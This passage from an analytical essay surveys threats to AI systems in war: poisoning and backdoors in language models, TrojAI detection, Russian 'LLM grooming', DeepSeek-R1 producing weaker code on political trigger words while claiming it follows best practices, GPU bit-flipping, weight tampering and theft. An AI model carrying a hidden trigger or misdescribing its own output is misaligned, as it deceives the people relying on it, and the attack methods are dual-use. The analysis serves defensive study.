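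The experiment also took far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005 percent of their data with 2,500 documents, which puts their main experiment at roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. Success grew with model size, rising for the file names from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. If that trend continued, current commercial models would be even more vulnerable, but the largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The planted behaviour was also one fixed command, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor that adapts to its circumstances would last as long.

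### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

An army that suspects a finished model contains a backdoor can try to detect it. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme for this purpose in 2020. Its research teams had to judge whether a model contained a backdoor, or "trojan", without relying on access to its training data, as anyone who downloads a model must. NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results.

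*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods that the teams developed. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

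Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. A typical version for images solves this problem for each label t:

minimise over m and p: Σ J(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ · Σ |m|

Here p is a pattern, and m is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers each image x. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model give the label t to nearly every image. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large masks. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost every image "lorry", and every other label requires a much larger patch, the model may well have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing.

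Trigger inversion also finds patterns that nobody planted. A model trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may label anything on grass a cow, and an enemy can exploit that shortcut as he would a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. An army should want to find them whatever their origin, but they make sabotage hard to prove. An examiner who discovers that a small patch stops a targeting model from recognizing targets may be unable to tell whether a rival put the weakness there.

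An image trigger is usually some pattern of pixels, but a trigger for a large language model can be any phrase, an abstract idea or the context of a whole conversation. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models. Methods that worked on images also took a lot of work to adapt to language.

A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it has been found. The TrojAI teams could reduce the threat, but they could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) likewise describes effective removal of a learned backdoor from a deployed language model as an open problem. An army can still limit what a backdoored model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions and screening its commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. For a targeting model, the equivalent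 might be a second model, trained on different data, that checks the same images.

### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that a state poisoned training data concerns civilian chatbots. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

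A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it found the claim in a web search while answering a user's question. Only learning the claim in training corrupts the model. If the claim came from a search, the chatbot's operator can block the website.

The evidence of intent is mostly circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the sites' main audience was probably machines, because the sites were so unpleasant for people to use. It called the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is more confident, judging that the network is almost certainly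 meant to shape chatbots' answers.

Leaked documents give firmer evidence about a different Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg story, describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files contain plans for imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence both people and chatbots. One plan for Germany called for 200,000 web pages and for "training" six AI platforms every month, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story on the news site Головне в Україні. European officials and researchers considered the files genuine, and Bloomberg confirmed from internet records that 42 of the websites in them had existed. The files make it more believable that the Pravda network has the same aim, but they are plans and don't establish that any model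 learned from the pages.

Estimates of the network's effect on chatbots differ widely. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of answers. A peer-reviewed audit in April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers by asking four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. The audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

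Nearly all the Pravda citations in the audit came in reply to narrow questions that hardly anyone except the network had written about. The audit attributes them to these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", rather than to grooming. The two can overlap, since a propagandist can invent a story because nobody else has covered it. GDI, a group that rates disinformation risks, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics of this kind in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Both repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI chose the questions for their lack of reliable coverage, so this figure does not contradict the audit's 5 percent.

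All these tests used chatbots that can search, so they provide little evidence about training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it.

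That is still 160 times the 250 documents in the Anthropic study, which DFRLab cites. But those 250 documents taught a model to respond to a string that almost nothing else on the web mentions, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with a great deal of other reporting, except in a data void.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorized the Pravda pages. It tests for memorization by giving a model the opening of an article and checking whether the model completes the rest, which works only on a base model, one not yet tuned to follow instructions. The training data for the best base model available, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.

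The same model could not reproduce articles from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved the pages without their text. At least one model has therefore memorized state propaganda, but nobody has demonstrated this for the Pravda network, and publishing many pages doesn't guarantee it.

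### DeepSeek and distrust of foreign open models

The other prominent case involves DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the American security firm CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure software when its instructions mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. In one example involving PayPal transactions, the code contained fixed passwords or keys and handled users' data insecurely. The code would not have run, but the model's response still described it as following PayPal's best practices.

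CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 combined 50 programming tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. CrowdStrike also tested other leading models for comparison. Without triggers, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases, Heal Security reports. Words such as "Falun Gong", "Uyghurs" or "Tibet" raised that rate by up to 50 percent, which would take it to about 28 or 29 percent.

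"Up to" suggests that the figure comes from the worst of the 121 sets. Each set had 250 runs, so even if every set had a true rate of 19 percent and the runs were independent, the highest rate would probably reach about 25 percent by chance. The reported rate is higher than that, but by less than the headline suggests. In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike cautions that the code is worse on average, not every time.

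CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the behaviour looks like a backdoor because particular words trigger it and ordinary tests miss it. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, is emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose has unintended effects on other behaviour. DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and the model may have learned to associate certain words with something bad, which affected its code. CrowdStrike did not find the intent implied by VentureBeat's claim that DeepSeek is "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations.

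The triggers also make a military plot less likely, since specifications for a Western targeting program would seldom mention Falun Gong. They would make more sense in a plan to harm dissident groups' software, and the published tests can't rule that out.

An army deciding whether to use the model doesn't need to know whether this was deliberate, because code that gets worse for hidden reasons is dangerous either way. VentureBeat also mentions a NIST finding that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent by feeding it malicious instructions. An enemy could exploit this weakness, though it isn't evidence of sabotage.

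A foreign model is easier to examine if its weights are published than if it runs only on its maker's computers. But the TrojAI results suggest that examining a large language model can't rule out tampering, so a cautious government may refuse to use the model even without proof that anyone tampered with it. Refusing means giving up a capable model that is free to download, and it protects the government only partly, because domestic models are trained on the same public web.

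### Why classified data are harder to poison

A targeting model is harder to poison than a chatbot. If a government photographs launchers with its own satellites and has cleared analysts label the images on a closed network, the data never pass through the public web. The covert poisoning that the Lieber Institute's article recommends would then require an insider, a contractor, a break-in, or dummy launchers realistic enough that analysts label them as real. The defender also has less data to check. A team can review 10,000 images one by one, which would be impossible with 260 billion tokens of text.

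Secrecy also deprives attackers of feedback. Unless they can query the finished model or see its output, they can't find out whether the poisoning worked or whether it still works in later versions. A planner would therefore be unwise to rely on such a backdoor on the first day of a war.

Few military systems are this isolated. Maven relied on commercial satellite images and on Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that models like Claude learn from enormous amounts of public text. An army that adapts a commercial model with its own secret documents is adding clean training to a model built on data it never controlled. In a similar experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived the clean training.

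Diluting outside material with more classified data may not help much either, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A commercial supplier that provides only 1 percent of a set of 100,000 images still provides 1,000 images. An army that has recorded where each image came from can remove that supplier's images and retrain the model when it learns of a breach. Without those records, it would have to re-examine all 100,000 images or keep using a model it can no longer trust.

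## Attacking chips, data centres and training runs

An army with clean data and a sound model still needs computers to run the model on. A rival can destroy or overload these computers, tamper with them so that they give wrong results, or keep the army from getting them.

After a missile strike, the victim knows at once what it has lost and can start moving the work elsewhere. Overloading is also easy to notice, because results arrive late. Suppose a headquarters can process 100 images a minute and its sensors send 90. If the enemy adds enough decoys and false signals to raise the flow to 110, the queue grows by 10 images a minute. After an hour it holds 600 images, and a new one waits six minutes, which may be long enough for a mobile launcher to drive away. Chinese military writers call this a "soft kill", according to Defense One. It does no lasting damage, and the queue clears after the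 enemy stops.

Silent corruption can do more harm because the victim keeps receiving results and keeps trusting them.

### Faults that pass for accidents

Large training runs often fail without any sabotage. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta traced most of them to hardware and attributed six to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. An engineer whose run fails will therefore suspect a bad chip or a bug long before suspecting a foreign intelligence service. A victim that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault may even redesign a part that worked, and it has no grounds to retaliate.

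But a closed cluster runs only its owner's programs, so a saboteur needs an insider, a supplier or a break-in. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied reports that the interference had caused more than $10 million of damage. No foreign state was involved, but the case suggests how much access even a junior insider can have.

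Crude faults also do the victim little harm. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If the model suddenly gets worse, they go back to the last good checkpoint, replace the suspect machine and lose perhaps a few hours. To do lasting damage, a saboteur has to introduce errors that are too small to notice and that later training won't undo.

Developers can also check results by repeating some of the work on other machines. Suppose a run takes a million steps and the developer repeats a random 1 percent of them. If a saboteur corrupts 1,000 steps, the chance that the developer repeats none of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. If only ten steps are corrupted, the chance is about 90 percent, but ten bad steps in a million may do no harm. Comparing the results is harder in practice, because chips working in parallel add numbers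 in varying orders, so reruns differ slightly even without tampering. A saboteur could hide an error within that variation.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who can run a program on the same chip as the victim may be able to alter the victim's data without access to the victim's files. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Activating one row repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it. If enough leaks before the next routine refresh, which comes every few hundredths of a second, a stored 0 can become a 1, or the reverse. Rowhammer attacks cause these changes deliberately. Many memory chips monitor for rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, so the attacker also activates decoy rows to overwhelm the chip's tracking.

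Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000. Many models store each weight w as a 16-bit number:

w = (−1)^s · 2^(e−15) · (1 + m/1024)

Here s is the sign, e is the five-bit exponent, and m takes the remaining ten bits. The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can outweigh the rest of the calculation. In the team's tests on five image-recognition models, flipping a single bit cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

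Damage that large would soon be obvious to anyone using the model. The test also assumed that error correction, which Nvidia recommended as the main defence, was off. With error correction on, the A6000 is thought to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three or more wrong bits can cause a false repair, and the A6000 then passes on corrupted data without a warning.

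Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, got past it by activating the target's neighbouring rows far more often than the decoys. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia card. The first attack had produced 16. In the memory they sampled, 387 of the 16-byte groups had two wrong bits, and two had three. With error correction on, the A6000 suffered about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stopped the card until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a commercial cloud. A card also reports itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank (a section of its memory), so an attacker who kept up that rate in a single bank could put the card out of service in about half a day.

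On these counts, an attacker searching for a silent error would cause nearly 200 crashes for each one he found. The ratio is rough because it rests on only two silent errors, but that many crashes would be hard to miss. Lin and colleagues also took control of the computer with error correction on, which is more dangerous for a military user. They exploited a delay of about 10 milliseconds between the card detecting an error and shutting down. An intruder with full control of a machine can edit the weights directly instead of relying on random bit flips.

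So far, these attacks have been shown to work only on cards with a type of memory called GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers could not compromise the newer types, GDDR6X and GDDR7. Large data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 use a different design, high-bandwidth memory. Laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older version of this memory, so it isn't immune in principle, but neither study attacked a GPU that uses it. Attackers must also run their own program on the victim's card, which is plausible in a shared commercial cloud but much less so in a classified data centre.

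### Tampering through management hardware

In October 2026 the American security firm Eclypsium demonstrated a more precise attack on an Nvidia computing platform. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, its researchers remotely altered a model's weights and greatly raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, a user with chest pain received advice from a model to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

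The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches a server's baseboard management controller or data processing unit, and certain security settings must be off. A baseboard management controller is a small computer that lets administrators run the server remotely, even when the server is off. A data processing unit is a separate processor that helps run the data centre, and an attacker who controls it can read and change the server's memory.

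Nvidia replied that the "hypothetical scenarios" it had reviewed contained nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts whom CNN consulted found the research credible, and one described the attack as fundamentally the same as earlier attacks on memory. This doesn't contradict Nvidia, since a known method still works on a badly configured server. Nvidia's own *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives reason to take the route seriously, as it describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in these controllers' software, and nine working attacks.

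An altered forecast about Taiwan would be more useful to a saboteur than a collapse in accuracy, because an analyst might accept it. CNN does not report how often the attack succeeded or whether the tampered model still answered other questions normally. A defender can compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare it with the checksum of a trusted copy. The comparison would reveal even one changed bit, unless the intruder also controlled the machine doing it.

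### Stuxnet

The best-known covert sabotage of a strategic programme targeted uranium centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected the plant's industrial controllers. The control network had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the program in on a portable drive or laptop, knowingly or not. The security company Symantec found that Stuxnet drove the centrifuge motors far above their normal speed and later almost stopped them, while hiding the changes from the operators. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

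The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The Times reported that the Obama administration estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear effort at 18 months to two years. That looks too high, because international inspectors' figures show that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010. Stuxnet probably slowed the plant's expansion, but it didn't stop enrichment or destroy the uranium Iran already had. By late 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

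A sabotaged training run might be easier to repair than Iran's centrifuges were, since developers can copy a checkpoint in minutes but Iran had to manufacture new machines. But the Iranians could see that their centrifuges were breaking, while a model that comes out slightly worse than it should have been leaves no broken equipment to examine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers using sabotage as a threat, but sabotage that passes for an accident can't serve that purpose.

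### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran openly attacked Amazon's data centres in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli offensive began, Shahed drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone that came down nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain. AWS initially reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

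Later reports mix confirmed strikes with unverified claims. The table is based on Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, except for Dubai's denial, which comes from Tom's Hardware, and the July claim, which comes from AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*.

| Date in 2026 | Site | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Two AWS sites, UAE | AWS confirmed direct hits |
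| 1 March | AWS site, Bahrain | AWS confirmed damage; Iran's intention is unclear |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | A missile hit it, apparently fired by US or Israeli forces |
| 1 April | AWS site, Bahrain | The Financial Times reported a drone strike; AWS confirmed new disruption that month |
| 2 April | Oracle site, Dubai | Iran claimed a strike; Dubai denied it |
| July | AWS site, Bahrain | Iran claimed a cruise missile strike, without independent confirmation at the time |

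The damage from Iran's strikes on AWS data centres has lasted much longer than CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* suggested when it judged the early damage moderate and the disruption extensive. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain operation or to one of its three UAE zones (clusters of one or more data centres). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story, explains that Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which was more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere between the two losses. Data stored only in the lost zones cannot be recovered, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain, UAE* (2026). AWS plans another update on Bahrain in early 2027,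 and The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) found no timetable for the UAE.

Iran said it attacked the data centres because of their military support. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes Iran's Fars news agency, which claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in the enemy's military and intelligence work. On 31 March, the Revolutionary Guard named 18 American companies as legitimate targets, partly because it suspected them of providing support with AI, Simanjuntak reports for the Asia Society. The suspicion had some basis, because AWS hosts Maven, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

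Neither Maven nor any other military AI was probably running in the buildings that Iran hit. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence of this, and American rules require cloud companies to keep the US military's data in the United States or on military premises unless an official approves an exception. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the sites were running, and suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs, probe and possibly disrupt military services, and unsettle the public. Georgia Tech's article adds that the sites may simply have been convenient targets because they were large, fragile and without their own air defences. Iran also described the strike it claimed in July as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear plant under construction, which suggests that AI was not the target. The evidence fits economic pressure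 better than an attempt to disable American targeting software.

An attacker trying to disable military AI could hit a data centre's cooling units and generators, which stand in the open, instead of its server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, noted that losing some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. The army could still run the trained model elsewhere if it had another copy and spare chips. A training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips in one place.

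In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran tried to frighten investors away from the Gulf's AI projects and failed. He also thinks the region can defend its data centres, since only 253 of 5,208 Iranian drones had struck anything by 6 May, or about one in 20. But an attacker can raise the odds of a hit by sending many drones at one building. If each drone independently has a one in 20 chance of hitting, 14 drones give about an even chance of at least one hit, and 47 give about a 90 percent chance. Reuters reported that by September the UAE was considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for its main AI campus.

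### Export controls

A government can also openly limit a rival's compute by refusing to sell it chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department argued that China was using such technology to speed up military decisions and improve planning and logistics. The controls also cover civilian buyers, because American officials doubt they can keep chips sold to Chinese companies from reaching the Chinese military.

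The rules score a chip by its total processing performance, the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. In October 2023 the department set its main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for the Chinese market. If calculation speed were the only limit, a training run that took 30 days on H100s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s. Inference with large language models often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the H20 does slightly faster than the H100. The threshold therefore slowed the training of new models more than the use of finished ones.

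American policy then loosened. The government had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, but that summer it agreed to let them resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 made these sales subject to case-by-case review and left Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips under tighter restrictions. Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

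The evidence on the controls' effect comes mostly from civilian companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the 2023 rules banned. Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

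Armed forces can also get by with far fewer chips than a company that trains leading language models. In its 2022 study *Silicon Twist*, CSET identified 97 AI chips in public Chinese military purchase records, nearly all of American design. The records are incomplete, and the purchases came before the controls. But an army that needs a few hundred chips to train a model on satellite images can probably buy them on the black market. The controls are more likely to hurt military uses that depend on the largest commercial models, such as planning software built on a language model.

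### The dispute over hidden functions

A state that runs its AI on a rival's chips has to consider whether they might have hidden functions. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

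Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. In a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. That would give Nvidia a reason not to add one, but a Chinese buyer can't confirm that a chip has no such switch by inspecting its tens of billions of transistors.

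China's suspicion that American AI chips could be tracked is better supported than its suspicion that they could be switched off remotely. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices, separate from the chips, in some server shipments to catch smugglers. In December, it reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was operating in. None of this would let the United States turn off a Chinese data centre, but location checks could be used to disable chips if a later rule required them to stop working in prohibited countries.

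The regulator also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because such doubts help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited the same distrust in arguing against the export controls. He said in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time. The purchase records in *Silicon Twist* suggest that Chinese military buyers had been willing to take that risk. A unit that buys smuggled chips takes a larger risk, because it can't ask the maker for support and doesn't know who handled the servers before they arrived.

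## Stealing models, and what knowledge gives an attacker

A state that can't get enough chips to train a leading model may try to steal or copy a finished one. It can then use the model itself, and it can also test attacks on its copy until one works, then use that attack on the original. An army that already has good models of its own would still want the enemy's to test attacks on.

### Attacks with and without the model

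In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and runs the model himself. He can calculate the gradient exactly, as in the fast gradient sign method, and repeat the calculation as often as he likes without the owner noticing.

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If these include the model's scores, he can estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time:

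∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ means that only the i-th value changes. The estimate takes two queries for each value, so one step on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 6,144 queries, and one step on a million-pixel image takes six million. Better methods need far fewer queries, but they all need the target model's outputs. An army can send queries to an enemy's commercial chatbot, but not to a targeting model on a closed network.

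An attacker who can't see inside the target model can use a transfer attack. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds a white-box attack against it, and tries the same altered inputs on the target. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on the answers of a commercial service that read handwritten digits. The service then misread 84 percent of the digits they had altered to fool the substitute.

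In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of knowledge about a target model. The target sorted small photographs into ten classes, and they had trained it on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. They ran the same seven-step attack on the target and on two substitutes, then measured how accurately the target classified the altered images.

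| What the attacker used to build the attack | Target's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 87.3% |
| A model with the same architecture but ordinary training | 86.0% |
| A model with the same architecture and the same defensive training | 64.2% |
| The target's own weights | 50.0% |

An attacker with the weights could lower the target's accuracy by 37 percentage points. Attacks built on a substitute trained in the same way did about 60 percent as much damage, and those built on a substitute with ordinary training did almost none, even though its architecture was identical to the target's. For this model, the training method was a much more valuable secret than the architecture. This may not generalize, because the images were tiny and attacks usually transfer more easily between models without defensive training.

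Recent attacks on commercial models have often worked without stolen weights. Li and colleagues, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), slightly altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene of their choosing. They worked out the changes using open image models, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A 2026 follow-up from the same group reported success rates of 100 percent against GPT-5, 97 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 percent against Claude 4.0.

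Stealing GPT-5's weights would therefore add nothing to this attack, while stealing Claude's might add a lot. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because the test counted a description as a success if it was similar enough to that of the chosen scene. The attacker must also change the image file itself, which he could do from outside the enemy's network only by publishing altered images and hoping the enemy's analysts collect them.

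### The facts most worth stealing

Zhang and colleagues argued that hiding objects from military AI is often infeasible, partly because of how much an attacker must know. They urged the Pentagon to study how leaks about its models would help an attacker. Published experiments support only a rough ranking of what to protect.

A model's weights help an attacker most, because the attacker can use them to search for failures the owner has never found. But weights don't help with problems outside the model. The RAND team had complete knowledge of the models in its desert test, and its printed patches still stopped working above about 100 feet.

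Training data are nearly as useful. With the data and the training method, an attacker can build a substitute like the better one in Madry's test. The attacker can also look for gaps in the data. If the images include no launchers in snow, for example, the model will probably be worse at detecting them there, so the attacker can put his launchers in snow in winter.

For an army without machine-learning engineers, a list of a model's known failures may be worth more than its weights. If a stolen test report shows that the model misses launchers parked against buildings, a commander can tell his drivers that same day to park there. The report loses its value once the developer fixes the problem.

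Sensor specifications help an attacker choose a method. Suppose a satellite's camera records one pixel for every 30 centimetres of ground. A patch of 1.2 by 0.8 metres, like the one on the car roof in Woo and Lee's study, would cover about four pixels by three, too few to show a detailed pattern. An attacker who knew this would buy nets instead. Retraining the model doesn't change the camera, so this knowledge can stay useful for as long as the satellite flies.

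Knowing only a model's architecture helps an attacker little, as Madry's table suggests, and knowing the number of weights or the overall accuracy helps even less. But if the army adapted a public model, an attacker who learns its name can download the original and use it as a substitute.

### How weights get out

The size of a model's weight file affects how hard it is to steal. At 16 bits per weight, a detection model with 60 million weights takes up 120 megabytes and fits on any memory card. A language model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. Sending it out of a data centre at 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, which gives the owner some chance of noticing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights.

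Models can leak without spies. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public message board in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. Military models can also be captured, because a drone that recognises targets by itself has to carry the model's weights. If the drone comes down intact behind enemy lines, only encryption or a self-erasing memory protects the weights.

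Russian espionage against drone makers is close to the military case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to break into Ukrainian and European organisations. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's architecture, hardware parts list and suppliers. Anthropic does not report that the kit contained model weights or that Russia has used it against a drone. But an attacker could use the parts list to identify the camera and the supplier list to choose which company to infiltrate next.

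Thieves also target the technology used to make models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

An outsider can sometimes extract a few of the weights just by asking questions. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix of weights W, which gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary:

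z = W·h

The final layer of an old OpenAI model called Ada turned 1,024 numbers into scores for about 50,000 tokens. Every list of scores was therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of the layer's weight matrix, whatever the prompt. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues collected enough lists to work out the number of columns and recover the matrix, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the scores, for less than $20. They recovered only one layer, which can't run by itself. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

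### What distillation copies

Distillation copies what a model does without taking its weights. The original is called the teacher, and the copy is the student. For each of the teacher's replies, training reduces this loss:

L = −Σ ln p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reply, and p_S is the probability the student assigns to that token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's reply. The most valuable replies include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then be trained on how to reach the answer as well as on the answer itself.

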